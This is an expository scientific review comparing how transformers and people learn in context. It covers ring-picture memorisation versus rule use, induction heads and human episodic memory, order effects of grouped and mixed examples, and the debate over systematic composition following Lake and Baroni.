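Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield chose the pictures for the recall test with the same frequencies as in training, so at α = 4 nearly every question concerned one picture that participants had already seen 139 times. Their score of 97.4% mostly means that they remembered one digit. At α = 0, participants had seen each picture once and scored 7.3%, which shows that people do not retain 150 arbitrary pairings after a single exposure but does not show that using the rule weakened their memory.

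The networks trained for 5,000 steps of 128 sequences each, or 640,000 trials, on 16,384 "pictures" that were lists of random numbers. Even at α = 0, each picture was therefore the query about 39 times on average, yet the transformers did not memorise the pairings. So the same α describes different amounts of repetition for people and networks. The agreement on a crossover near α = 1 is also approximate, because people trained at only four values of α.

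The networks needed over 4,000 times as many trials as the people had. Part of the reason must be that the people could already recognise a repeated picture and count steps around a circle, and had instructions to look for a rule.

The shared pattern also has a simple explanation. Any learner that can both memorise and follow a rule, and settles on whichever gives correct answers sooner, would show it. Memorising is useless when no picture ever returns. But it is enough when one picture accounts for 93% of the trials, so the learner has little reason to look for a rule, even though the rule holds every time. The account by Wurgaft and colleagues, in which the strategy a network learns depends on a trade-off between the strategy's fit and its complexity, predicts something similar without reference to people.

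Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield also trained feed-forward networks, which have no attention, and LSTMs, which read a sequence one item at a time and keep a running memory. Both learned the training task, but neither reliably learned to use the ring. Chan and colleagues got the same result with recurrent networks, the family that includes LSTMs. This complicates the comparison with people, because the brain is more like a recurrent network than a transformer. However, other researchers have found conditions under which networks without attention do learn in context, so these failures may reflect the particular training rather than a fixed limit.

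### Learning the rule and the pairings together

Chan and colleagues reported a "sweet spot" at α = 1, where networks kept high accuracy both on new characters and on recall of the ten most common training characters. They pointed out that word frequencies in natural languages also have an exponent of about 1. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield dispute that a single network does both. At α = 1, some of their networks learned to use the context and others memorised, so an average over many networks could look like a mixture that no individual network had learned. Larger networks, with up to ten layers, showed the same split. But Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield used different networks and data from Chan and colleagues, so they have not shown that the earlier averages hid this split too. Chan and colleagues had also warned that the sweet spot might move with the training conditions.

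In the first experiment, only 5 of 127 people did well on both tests. This may be because the training data usually rewarded only memory or only rules, rather than because the two conflict. The second experiment tested this with a shuffled mix of trials, half with pictures that were all equally likely and half with α = 2. With this mix, 17 of 50 people (34%) and about 31 of 50 transformers (62%) did well on both tests. On average, people scored 65.6% on new pictures and 57.4% on remembered ones.

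To measure this for each person, Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield rescaled both scores so that chance is 0 and perfection is 1, then multiplied them:

D = (new − 0.1)/0.9 × (remembered − 0.1)/0.9

The index D is zero if either score is at chance. Its average was 0.27 after mixed training, 0.08 after α = 2 and −0.02 after α = 0. If people's scores on the two tests were unrelated, the averages above would give a D of 0.62 × 0.53 = 0.33 after mixed training. The actual average was lower, so people who did well on one test may have done slightly worse on the other, but the gap is about as large as the measurement uncertainty. Any competition between the two strategies within a person therefore seems mild.

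### Variety first or repetition first

The third experiment kept the mixed data but separated the two halves in time. One group of 50 people had two blocks of varied pictures and then two blocks of repetitive ones. Another group had the reverse order. (The paper's methods section swaps the labels of the two orders. This is probably a slip, because its results, figure and discussion agree with each other.)

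People who started with variety did better on new pictures and followed the rule more often on conflict trials, as the researchers had predicted before collecting the data. Their recall was as good as the other group's. People who had found the rule could still memorise pairings later, but people who had begun by memorising had trouble finding the rule.

Transformers did badly in either order. When training started with variety, they learned to use the ring, then lost that ability as they memorised the repeated pictures. When it started with repetition, they memorised the pairings, then lost them as they learned the rule. This is catastrophic interference, a long-known weakness of neural networks in which later training overwrites what the network learned earlier.

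The advantage for people is less secure than the main result. For the index D, comparing the two orders gave a P value of 0.036 but a Bayes factor of 0.97, meaning the data were about equally likely with and without an effect. Two other groups saw blocks that alternated between varied and repetitive pictures, and no comparison involving them was significant. The evidence therefore favours variety first over repetition first, but not over alternation. People also had only 60 trials in each half, so they had far less later training that could overwrite the rule than the transformers had.

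Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield conclude in their abstract that "only people benefit from curricula", meaning planned training orders. Two later experiments show that this claim is too broad. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to copy either the first or the last symbol of a string, with four examples in the prompt to indicate which. When both tasks were equally common throughout training, only 22 of 100 networks generalised to new sequences. When one task started at 90% of the training data and fell gradually to 50%, all 100 did. The networks may have avoided the overwriting seen in the ring task because they trained on both tasks throughout.

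In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (2026), Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues compared people with networks on a task where one feature correctly sorts six of eight cartoon bugs and the other two are exceptions. Each network received the same trials as one participant. Starting with no exceptions and gradually increasing their share helped both people and networks. The proportion who learned the rule and its exceptions rose from 44% to 65% among people and from 41% to 51% among networks. These were simple feed-forward networks that took no context as input. The researchers chose the networks' settings to match human learning curves, but the gradual order improved accuracy on the exceptions in 34 of the 35 settings they tried. So a planned order can help networks, and the difference in the ring experiment probably comes more from training in separate blocks than from curricula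 in general.

### How an induction head finds the digit

To see how a transformer applies the rule, Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield looked inside one trained at α = 0. It had two attention layers with a single attention head in each, followed by a small classifier. The network reads the ring as a sequence with the query at the end:

dog, 4, car, 7, tree, 2, boat, 9, …, car → ?

The first attention head links each digit to the picture three positions before it. As well as the digit itself, the activations at the 2 then carry information about the car, and those at the 7 carry information about the dog. The head does this for the whole sequence at once, before the model uses the query.

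The second attention head compares the query, a car, with the earlier positions. The position of the 2 now carries information about a car, so it gets most of the attention. The head copies the 2, and the network outputs it.

This is an induction head like the one in the counting circuit that Gibson and colleagues traced, except that the first layer attends three positions back instead of one. The weights store that offset permanently. The network doesn't need to have seen a car before. The circuit compares the picture in the centre with the pictures in the ring, so a new picture works as well as an old one.

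The circuit is hard to classify as either learning or pattern completion. The pairing of the car with 2 is new information that the network gets from the context. But the network uses a fixed look-up procedure already built during training, which is close to what people usually mean by completing a pattern.

### What people look at

In a fourth experiment, 40 people did the task in person, half trained at α = 0 and half at α = 2. During the tests, the researchers blurred the display except for a window about the size of one picture, which participants moved with the mouse. The mouse's path therefore showed what participants looked at and in what order.

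People trained on varied pictures looked at the central picture, searched the ring for its copy, and then moved three steps clockwise to the digit. With new pictures, they reached the copy on 84.5% of trials and the correct digit on 82.8%, compared with 43.0% and 32.6% for people trained on repetitive pictures. Any approach to within 20% of the screen's height counted as reaching an item, and neighbouring items on a ring that fits the screen are at most about 22% of that height apart. Some of the second group's hits were therefore probably accidental, but this cannot explain the difference between the groups.

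Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield take the result as a sign that people and transformers both use an induction mechanism, in which one operation binds a picture to its digit and another searches for the matching picture. However, there are good reasons to doubt that the mechanisms in people and transformers are very similar.

The mouse paths are strong evidence of which information people used, but they reveal little about how people processed it. Anyone who answers by the rule has to find the copy and then the digit, so even a person using a written checklist would produce the same path. The small window also kept people from seeing several items together, so the experiment could not show whether they would search one item at a time in a normal display.

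The order of the operations also differs. The network binds pictures to digits before it searches, whereas people find the picture first and then bind it to its digit. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield acknowledge that the network binds every pair in parallel while people bind only one.

The network was also so small that an induction head was one of the few solutions available. The task was to copy from a fixed distance, the network received exact positions in its input, and its two attention heads allowed only two look-ups. A larger network, or a task that required inferring the distance from the ring, would give a more informative comparison. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield warn in their discussion against concluding that people and transformers share an algorithm.

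*Linguistics and Human Brain*, a 2026 review that appears to describe this experiment, omits that caution. It calls the networks large language models and takes the findings as support for the human-like nature of in-context learning. But the networks in this experiment represented each item with 16 numbers and were not trained on any text.

### Induction heads and human memory

Other work compares induction heads with human episodic memory, the memory for particular events. When people study a list of words and then recall them in any order, recalling one word tends to bring back others near it in the list, more often those after it than those before. Someone who has studied "lemon, chair, river, glove" and has just recalled "chair" is most likely to say "river" next. Similarly, when "chair" appears a second time in a transformer's input, an induction head makes the model more likely to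 predict "river".

Ji-An, Benna and colleagues (2024), in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, made the comparison precise with an established model of human recall, called contextual maintenance and retrieval (CMR). In CMR, each word becomes associated with a slowly changing mental context:

new context = ρ × old context + β × context brought in by the current word

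Here β sets how quickly the context changes, and ρ keeps its overall size constant. In the simplest version, if β = 0.7, the latest word contributes 0.7 to the context, the one before it 0.5 and the one before that 0.36. Neighbouring words therefore have similar contexts. Recalling a word brings back its old context, which cues the words studied near it. With β = 1, the context holds only the latest word, and the simplest version recalls the list in its original order, as an ideal induction head would.

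Ji-An and colleagues showed that CMR has the same structure as one of two known kinds of induction head. In this kind, the first layer finds the earlier occurrence of the current word and passes on its position, and the second layer looks up what came next. As Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield describe it, the ring network belongs to the other kind, which binds first and then searches. The people in the mouse-tracking experiment found the match before the digit, which is more like CMR. So even if both networks and people use something like induction, they may use different versions.

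Ji-An and colleagues tested 12 language models, including GPT-2, the Pythia family and Llama3-8B. They gave the models random sequences of tokens that repeated, and measured how strongly each attention head attended to positions around the earlier occurrence. For the heads that behaved most like induction heads, CMR fitted these measurements with an average error of 0.05 to 0.12. A bell curve with the same number of adjustable values had an error of about 1. The fitted β values were in a similar range to those from human recall.

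Ji-An and colleagues also disabled the 10% of attention heads that best fitted CMR, a model of human recall, and tested the models on ordinary web text. In most of the models, this reduced the benefit of a longer context more than disabling the same number of random heads did. The heads evidently matter for in-context learning, but the researchers note that some property other than their resemblance to human memory could be responsible. The comparison with human memory is also indirect, because CMR describes which words people recall without establishing how the brain recalls them.

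Chan and colleagues liken a transformer's weights to the cortex, which learns slowly, and its context to the hippocampus, which quickly stores recent events. Researchers think the hippocampus stores these events by changing its connections, while a transformer stores its context in activations. But Chan and colleagues cite work showing that the two forms of storage can be mathematically equivalent for retrieval.

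### A task with more inference

Copying a digit from a fixed distance requires very little reasoning, so Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield tried a second task, on transformers only. Each problem involved six pictures in a hidden order. The context gave all the comparisons between neighbours, such as "picture 4 > picture 3" and "picture 3 > picture 2". The network then had to compare two pictures that were two places apart, such as 4 and 2. The context does not include that comparison, so the task is one of transitive inference.

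Repetition had the same effect as before. The transformers could solve the problem for a new set of pictures when all the sets were equally common in training, but relied on memorised answers when a few sets dominated. So the link between varied training and use of the context extends beyond simple copying, at least in these networks.

The task may still require less inference than it seems to. The highest picture never appears as the smaller one in a comparison, and the lowest never appears as the larger. Two of the four pairs that are two places apart include one of these end pictures, so a network could answer them without connecting any comparisons. The other two pairs do require connecting comparisons, but only two of them, and the network had practised on questions of the same form throughout its training. Testing longer chains of comparisons would better show whether the network had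 learned to reason from them or had learned a procedure for this one distance.

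## How the order of examples affects people and networks

In the ring experiment, people did better when varied pictures came before repetitive ones, while transformers lost whatever they had learned first. *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks* (Russin, Pavlick and Frank, 2025) describes transformers that respond to the order of examples much as people do. The two findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of order. A transformer can receive examples in sequence within a single prompt or across weight updates, and the same order can help in one case and hurt in the other.

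### Grouped and mixed study in people

Psychologists have disagreed about whether people learn better when related examples are grouped together (blocking) or presented in random order (interleaving). The answer seems to depend partly on whether the material follows a simple rule. Russin and colleagues started from a 2016 experiment by Sharon Noh and colleagues, in which people learned to sort items with two features, such as the length and angle of a line. In one version, the category depended on a single feature, so short lines might be in category A and long ones in category B. In the other, it depended on both features together, in a way that no short verbal rule described.

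People learned the simple rule better from grouped examples (d = 0.47, where d is the difference between two group averages in standard deviations). When there was no simple rule, they learned better from mixed examples (d = 0.33). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the better group outscored about 68% of the other group in the first case and 63% in the second. These effects are modest, and many people's scores must not have fit the overall pattern.

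Dekker, Otto and Summerfield (2022), in *Curriculum learning for human compositional generalization*, studied a task that needs more inference. Participants saw a coloured shape and had to move a pirate to the matching place on the screen. Colour determined the horizontal position and shape the vertical one, or the other way round, but nobody told them this. One of the shapes was a crab, and Russin and colleagues describe the cues as coloured animals. With five colours and five animals there are 25 pairs, and a learner studies only nine of them, for example:

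| | Bear | Alligator | Lion | Elephant | Wolf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (1, 1) | (1, 2) | (1, 3) | (1, 4) | (1, 5) |
| Green | | | | (2, 4) | |
| Blue | | ? | | (3, 4) | |
| Yellow | | | | (4, 4) | |
| Grey | | | | (5, 4) | |

A learner can work out where the blue alligator goes from the other examples. All the red animals have 1 as their first coordinate and all the elephants have 4 as their second, so colour sets the first coordinate and the animal sets the second. The blue elephant's first coordinate is 3 and the red alligator's second coordinate is 2, so the blue alligator goes at (3, 2).

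In grouped study, the learner sees all the red animals and then all the elephants, so only one feature and one coordinate change at a time. In mixed study, a red bear at (1, 1) may come just before a blue elephant at (3, 4), so it is unclear which feature changed which coordinate. After grouped study, 47 of 58 people generalised to the unseen pairs, compared with 36 of 60 after mixed study. When the positions followed a circular layout (distance from the centre and angle), 57 of 62 people generalised after grouped study and 48 of 60 after mixed study, a difference that narrowly missed significance.

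Participants had more practice than few-shot generalisation usually involves. They went through the nine pairs 14 times, with a test after each round. Dekker and colleagues identified generalisers from the last seven rounds, by which time participants had seen every studied pair at least eight times. Most participants probably also arrived with useful expectations. In a preliminary exercise, 266 of 476 people arranged the cues in a grid without being asked, and these people later did better on the grid task. Grouping helped even within this subgroup, so it does more than suggest the idea of a grid.

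Studies of other changes in order have found larger effects or none. In *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition*, people who learned part of a compound rule before the whole gave answers to new cases that matched the intended rule 44.7% of the time, compared with 22.6% for people who had the two phases in reverse. The new cases were ambiguous enough, though, that other answers were defensible. *The curriculum effect in visual learning* found no significant difference between shuffled tasks and tasks ordered from easy to hard.

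### One network in three states

Russin and colleagues gave transformers text versions of both tasks. They also made a "rotated" version of each task, in which both features affect the category in one task and each coordinate in the other. They then tested the network in three states.

In the first state, the network could learn only through its weights, because the researchers trained it from scratch on one task. In the second, it could learn only from context. The researchers meta-trained it on 12,000 related tasks, froze its weights, and put the examples of a new task in the prompt, 32 for categories and nine for coordinates. In the third, the meta-trained network could use its context while the researchers also updated its weights. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

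| Task and state | Simple rule, grouped | Simple rule, mixed | Rotated, grouped | Rotated, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categories, weights only | 50 | 100 | 50 | 98 |
| Categories, context only | 99 | 89 | 71 | 63 |
| Categories, both | 99 | 89 | 62 | 100 |
| Coordinates, weights only | 45 | 100 | 51 | 100 |
| Coordinates, context only | 100 | 23 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Coordinates, both | 100 | 23 | 63 | 100 |

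When the network learned only by changing its weights, grouping the examples made it forget category A while it trained on category B, and it ended with exactly half its answers right. Mixed training prevented this. But even when the network got all nine studied coordinates right, it did badly on the other 16, so it had memorised the pairs without learning the rule.

When the network could learn only from context, it solved new rule-based problems and did better when the prompt grouped the examples. It had much more trouble with the rotated tasks. When it could also change its weights, its errors on those tasks caused it to learn that way, and mixed training worked better. The network with both kinds of learning therefore matched the human pattern for categories, in which grouping works better when there are simple rules and mixing works better when there are not. For the rotated coordinate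 task, the same pattern is a prediction about people, because Dekker and colleagues had not tested them on that version.

The match between people and networks is less direct than the table suggests, because the rows for both kinds of learning combine two measures. Under a simple rule, the scores are for new items before any weight update, so they repeat the row above. In the rotated tasks, the scores are for studied items after weight training. Russin and colleagues report that further weight training quickly raised accuracy on the mixed, rule-based category task. The network showed its preference for grouping on that task in its first attempt, whereas Dekker and colleagues still found one in people after many rounds of feedback.

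The network also evidently depended on grouping far more than people did. On the coordinate task, grouping raised the share of people who generalised from 60% to 81% and the network's share of correct answers from 23% to 100%, though these are different measures.

The two studies also selected their learners differently. Dekker and colleagues excluded 127 of 605 participants for poor accuracy on the studied locations, but kept people who learned those locations and failed to generalise. Russin and colleagues excluded networks that scored under 90% when learning new tasks from context. Their appendix reports 270 answers across ten tasks of nine pairs each, which suggests that only three of ten networks remained for the coordinate task.

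### Few errors and little change in the weights

Psychologists often attribute the two human patterns to two learning systems, one that tests explicit rules and another that slowly builds up associations. Russin and colleagues propose that a single network can produce both patterns if it learns in two ways, from the examples in its context and through changes to its weights. The size of the weight changes depends on the error in the network's predictions, so the weights change little when the network can already predict the right answer from its context.

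The size of this effect follows from the training loss. The networks learned by minimising cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability p that the network gives to the right answer. The gradient with respect to the right answer's score, just before the network turns scores into probabilities, is

p − 1

If the context lets the network assign the right answer a probability of 0.99, the gradient is −0.01. If the network assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of two answers, the gradient is −0.5, which is 50 times as large. The weight updates don't differ by exactly this ratio, because the researchers used Adam, a training method that rescales each step by the recent size of the gradients.

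This account predicts a trade-off. A network that easily infers the rule from its context should generalise quickly but store little, so it should do badly once the examples are removed. If it has difficulty inferring the rule, it should generalise more slowly but remember more.

To test this, Russin and colleagues trained the network's weights on a new task while randomly blocking its attention to examples in the prompt, each with a set probability. They measured flexibility as accuracy on new items with the same amount of blocking, and retention as accuracy on the studied items with all the examples blocked. More blocking worsened generalisation from context, slowed learning and increased errors during training, but improved later retention. The trade-off appeared in both tasks, and adding noise to the attention mechanism had similar effects.

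The result fits the prediction, but errors are not the only possible cause. A network whose examples are often blocked during training gets practice at answering without them, which the retention test requires and a network that always has its examples never gets. One could separate the two explanations by blocking the examples while reducing the weight updates to the size found in a network that makes few errors. If retention stayed high, practice would be the better explanation.

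People show a similar trade-off. In experiments on learning from reward that Russin and colleagues review, participants had to learn which response went with each picture. With only a few pictures, they could keep the pairings in working memory and reached near-perfect accuracy after a few presentations. With more pictures, they needed many more presentations but later remembered the pairings better. Recordings of electrical brain activity showed weaker prediction-error signals when working memory could handle the task. Weaker signals also predicted poorer retention and, in separate work, better generalisation of a hidden rule.

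Frank, who co-authored several of these studies, explains the link in Brown University's *Researchers uncover similarities between human and AI learning* (2025). He says errors cue the brain to update long-term memory, while error-free actions learned in context make behaviour more flexible without engaging long-term memory in the same way. The brain recordings make this explanation more plausible than behavioural data alone would, but they are correlational. People under a heavy load also get more practice at retrieving answers from long-term memory, so the alternative explanation for the network could apply to them too.

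The parallel holds only while the network's weights can change. If they are frozen, the network retains nothing, however many errors it makes.

### What the meta-training put in

The network's bias toward grouped examples and simple rules came from its meta-training. In the main experiments, all 12,000 meta-training tasks followed a simple rule, and every prompt grouped its examples. Russin and colleagues chose this design to produce both biases, and they confirmed that the choice of meta-training tasks determines whether grouping gives an advantage.

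The network was good at what it had practised, so it can't explain why people learn simple rules better from grouped examples. People may have had similar practice, since teachers and textbooks tend to keep related examples together, but the experiment does not test this. Russin and colleagues leave open whether the human preference comes from evolution, experience or the structure of the brain.

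Other parts of the result depend less on the design. Nobody trained the network to forget under grouped weight updates, or to shift from context to weights when the context fails. Both behaviors follow from how it learns, and they support the conclusion that opposite order effects in different tasks do not by themselves prove that people have two separate learning systems. They are weaker evidence that people learn the same way, because forgetting in the network was severe, whereas the human advantage from mixing is modest. Russin and colleagues also acknowledge that the brain has ways to limit such forgetting. Another possible reason mixing helps people is that the differences between the categories are easier to notice when an A comes right after a B.

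Dekker and colleagues explained the benefit of grouping differently. Only 1 of 58 ordinary networks generalised on their task after grouped training, and none of 60 did after mixed training. The researchers then added a second set of weights that acts as gates. A gate opens between an input and an output when the two repeatedly change together. During the run of red animals, only the animal and the vertical position change, so the gate between them opens while the others stay shut. This network generalised in both conditions and did better after grouped training, although the number of generalisers barely differed (47 of 58 and 45 of 60). The researchers designed the gates to reproduce the human pattern, so a good match is again weak evidence. But the gates could explain why grouping would help a learner that has never practised on grouped tasks. People in the study also tended to learn one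 dimension before the other, as expected if they attended to one at a time.

The meta-training is also relevant to whether the network was learning the new tasks or recognising them. The category task may have left very little to learn. If the boundary always fell in the middle of the scale, as in the example that Russin and colleagues give, there were only four possible rules for any pair of features, because either feature could matter and either half of its scale could be A. Choosing among four rules already familiar from meta-training would be close to task recognition.

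The network's score on the rotated category task also supports the recognition reading, which predicts that a network given a new task will apply the nearest familiar kind of rule. When the true boundary runs diagonally through the middle of a square grid, a rule that uses just one feature still sorts about 75% of the items correctly. The network scored 71% with grouped examples, so it may have been using such a rule.

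The coordinate task is better evidence of task learning. Five colours can be ordered in 120 ways, as can five animals, and either feature can set the horizontal position, which gives 120 × 120 × 2 = 28,800 possible tasks. The network had trained on at most 12,000 of these, and it made no errors on the others when the examples were grouped. It must have worked out the position of each colour and animal from the prompt and combined them.

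The network could do this only within the family of rules it had learned. A rotated grid still follows a rule, because the step from the red elephant to the red alligator also leads from the blue elephant to the blue alligator. For example, if the red elephant is at (2, 4) and the red alligator is at (4, 2), the step is (2, −2). Adding that step to the blue elephant's position, (4, 6), puts the blue alligator at (6, 4). The network got less than 1% of such problems right from context, so it had not learned a method general enough for both rotated and unrotated grids.

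### Language models and grouped prompts

Language models can help check how much the results depend on meta-training, because text from the web is not arranged to favour these tasks. Russin and colleagues gave the nine colour-and-animal pairs to GPT-3.5 and to Llama 2, which has about 70 billion weights. Both generalised well to the unseen pairs under the simple rule and poorly when the grid was rotated. Llama 2 answered 94% correctly from grouped examples and 83% from mixed ones. The main text reports an advantage for grouping in both models, but in the appendix the advantage for GPT-3.5 was not statistically significant (P = 0.1), and the researchers had collected less data on that model.

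The Llama 2 result shows that training on ordinary text can produce a preference for grouped examples without any special design. Russin and colleagues suspect, though they acknowledge this is a guess, that the preference comes from the way people write, since a text usually deals with one thing before it moves to the next. The models had also learned in training that colours and animals are separate kinds of property, which people know too. The experiment is now mostly of historical interest as evidence about language models in general, because both models are several generations old. A stronger model might solve the mixed version just as well, and then the order would make no visible difference.

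Grouped prompts can also change which procedure a network learns. In *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning*, Lee, Lampinen and colleagues (2025) trained eight-layer transformers to raise b to the power aˣ and give the remainder after division by 59, where a and b were hidden numbers. One set of networks trained on prompts with a block of examples for aˣ, then a block for bˣ, then a block for the combined problem. Another set saw the same kinds of examples, but no prompt included both the parts and the combined problem.

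On new pairs of a and b, networks trained with the grouped prompts made fewer errors on the combined problem and could often solve it before seeing any combined example. When Lee and colleagues generated the first two blocks with the wrong values of a and b, networks trained with short combined blocks failed and did not recover as correct combined examples followed, so they must have been relying on the parts. Networks trained with 16 combined examples and only four of each part recovered slightly, so they seem to have used a mixture of strategies. The layout of the training prompts thus affected how the networks later used a prompt.

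### Order within a prompt and order during training

Russin and colleagues observed that grouping examples had opposite effects in the same kind of network. Grouping them within the prompt improved performance on simple rules when the weights were frozen. When the network could learn only by changing its weights, grouping the updates hurt performance on every task. The researchers usually arranged the prompt and the updates in the same order, but these two conditions show the effects separately.

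All the examples in a prompt are available together, so the network can still attend to the red animals when it reaches the elephants. Grouping therefore doesn't make it forget earlier examples, and can make the rule easier to find. When a network learns through successive weight updates, it has no such access to earlier examples, so grouping the examples leads to catastrophic interference.

The transformers in the ring experiment were in the second situation. Each training sequence held one ring and one query, so the context did not include earlier trials. Changing the order of the blocks could therefore affect the networks only through their weights. The experiment did not test order inside a prompt, so it does not rule out a benefit there. Order can also help during weight training, as it did for the networks that Bruijns and Rubruck trained with gradually changing mixtures.

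People fit more than one of these situations. During an experiment they remember some recent trials, as a transformer has access to its prompt, and they also form longer-lasting memories from the same trials. A benefit from order could come from either kind of memory. A closer comparison would use a transformer meta-trained on many ring rules and put a whole session of trials, with the correct answers, into its prompt. Half the prompts would start with varied pictures and half with repetitive ones, and the network would have to find the three-step rule without changing its weights.

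## Made-up commands and logical rules

The ring task had one fixed rule, and the coloured-animal task combined two features in one fixed way. Language allows far more combinations. Someone who has just learned "skip" can follow "skip twice" or "skip backwards" without seeing an example of either. Two experiments compare people and transformers on rules with this kind of structure. Both include an analysis of individual answers, so they can compare the mistakes people and transformers make as well as their overall accuracy.

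### Learning an invented language

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, gave people 14 examples of an invented language and asked them to translate ten new commands into rows of coloured circles. The words and colours varied between participants. With one assignment, the examples would include lines like these:

| Command | Output |
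|---|---|
| dax | red |
| wif | green |
| lug | blue |
| zup | yellow |
| dax fep | red red red |
| wif blicket dax | green red green |
| dax kiki lug | blue red |

A learner can work out that "fep" repeats the colour before it three times, "blicket" puts the first colour on both sides of the second, and "kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after. Further examples showed that "kiki" applies last. "Zup" appeared only by itself in the examples, so every longer command with "zup" was new. In "zup blicket dax kiki lug", the first three words give yellow red yellow. "Kiki" then moves the blue from "lug" to the front, so the answer is blue yellow red yellow.

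The 25 participants got 80.7% of the new commands exactly right, and 72.5% of those whose outputs were longer than any in the examples. The examples stayed on the screen, so the test did not depend on memory. Lake and Baroni excluded five other people who failed attention checks, and dropped answers from participants who could not reproduce the examples.

The network was a standard transformer with about 1.4 million weights. Lake and Baroni meta-trained it on 100,000 problems of this kind, each with its own randomly generated language, then froze the weights and put the 14 examples in its context. The same architecture trained only on the 14 examples got none of the new commands right in any of ten runs.

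| | People | Meta-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct answers with longer outputs | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Share of errors with one circle for each word | 24.4% | 56.3% |
| Share of errors on "kiki" that kept the original word order | 23.3% | 13.8% |

The network's accuracy closely matches people's largely because of how it was trained. During meta-training, Lake and Baroni replaced the correct answer in 20% of cases with the output of a procedure that imitated human errors, and they chose that percentage to match human accuracy. A coin flip decided whether the procedure gave one circle per word or sometimes swapped the two arguments of a function word. This probably explains why one-circle-per-word errors were more than half of the network's errors but only a quarter of people's. When the researchers took the network's most probable answer instead of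 sampling from its predictions, the best of ten training runs made no errors.

The order of difficulty is better evidence because the researchers did not set it directly. Commands that were harder for people also tended to be harder for the network, with a correlation of 0.79 across the ten commands.

Lake and Baroni also compared models by the log-likelihood of people's answers, which is higher (closer to zero) when a model assigns more probability to the answers people gave. The network scored −358. A symbolic model with the correct rules built in scored −357 when it made the same kinds of error as people, and −539 when its errors were random. The network therefore predicted people's answers no better than a model with the rules built in, but it has the advantage of having learned to find such rules through training.

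In a second task, 29 other people guessed the outputs of seven commands without any examples. Seventeen gave each word its own colour and kept the colours in the order of the words. Networks trained on some participants' guesses predicted the others' guesses much better than a symbolic model with three human biases built in (−693 against −1,009). Part of this advantage must come from the networks' freedom to fit other patterns in the human data.

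Meta-training also helped networks handle new words and new combinations of known words on two existing benchmarks, but not longer outputs or new sentence structures. In SCAN, a network translates commands such as "walk twice" into actions. After a single example of "jump", an ordinary transformer failed on 99% of longer commands that used the word, while the meta-trained one failed on 0.2%. In two tests of new combinations of known words, the ordinary transformer failed on 51% and 100% of commands, and the meta-trained one on less than 0.1%. The meta-trained network failed every time on SCAN commands that needed longer outputs than any in training, and on three kinds of new sentence structure in COGS, a benchmark in which a network translates English sentences into logical formulas. The invented-language task also required longer outputs than its study examples, but they stayed within the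 eight-circle limit used in meta-training.

### The dispute over systematic composition

Lake and Baroni presented their result as an answer to Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who argued in 1988 that neural networks cannot explain why human thought is systematic. For example, anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". A system that builds thoughts by applying rules to symbols can understand both if it can understand either, because the two sentences have the same parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that nothing about a neural network ensures this.

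*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) argues that Lake and Baroni addressed the wrong question. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could behave systematically, but they asked why no mind understands "John loves Mary" without also understanding "Mary loves John". If a language has only two names and one verb, it has four possible sentences. A network could store all four as a list and handle them perfectly, but the list wouldn't explain why we never find a mind that understands only three.

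This is a fair reading of the 1988 argument, though symbolic theories do not fully meet the same standard. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reviews an argument by the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa that a system can build complex representations from parts without those representations being systematically related. Goodale and Mascarenhas concede that one could design a symbolic system in which "John" may only come first, but they argue that this restriction would need a special justification that systematicity does not.

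A defender of Lake and Baroni could say that training plays the same role. If training on many languages with freely combining words reliably produced networks that combine new words freely, it would explain their systematicity. The critics' best evidence concerns whether it does so reliably, which is an empirical question.

Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the version of the network that Lake and Baroni had trained only on correct answers. They kept the study examples but generated 100 new commands from the same rules, and ran each command with every assignment of words to colours. The network got 51 commands right under every assignment, 24 under only some, and 25 under none.

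One difficult command has the form "dax blicket zup kiki zup fep", for which the right answer is yellow yellow yellow red yellow red. The network answered correctly for 46% of the assignments of colours to words. The network scored 62% when the word that appeared only by itself stood for green, but 16% when that word stood for yellow. The choice of colour should make no difference to a learner that has found the rule. Shuffling the study examples, as Lake suggested, raised the overall score to 64%.

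Goodale and Mascarenhas call this command a minor variation on one that the network had handled well, "zup blicket zup kiki zup fep". But the answer to the original command is six yellow circles, so a network that put the pieces in the wrong order would still get it right. The original command was therefore much easier, and success on it was weak evidence of systematic composition.

Goodale and Mascarenhas's tests of repetition are more damaging. In meta-training, the output of every function word had between two and eight circles. The network could learn a new word that meant "repeat three times", but not one that meant "repeat nine times" or "repeat once". A limit on the length of its answers might explain the failure at nine, but not the failure at one. When they trained another network without any rules of length four, it could not reliably learn "repeat four times", although it had practised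 shorter and longer repetitions.

Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, examined how new the test languages were. Of the 200 languages Lake and Baroni had held out for validation, 179 used a combination of operations that had already occurred in training, if one ignores which word and which colour plays which part. On its three worst languages, the network got 41%, 52% and 54% of the commands right. In one of them, it confused the word for "twice" with the word for "thrice", even though several examples made the meaning of "thrice" clear. Woydt and colleagues seem to have tested the version that had also trained on human-style errors, so it may have learned to make some of these mistakes. That training can hardly explain a score of 41%, since 80% of the training answers were correct.

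Neither group of critics tested people on its new items. It is hard to imagine someone who understands "three times" and "five times" but can't learn a word for "four times". It is less clear that people would do better than the model on the longer commands, because they also made mistakes on Lake and Baroni's original ones.

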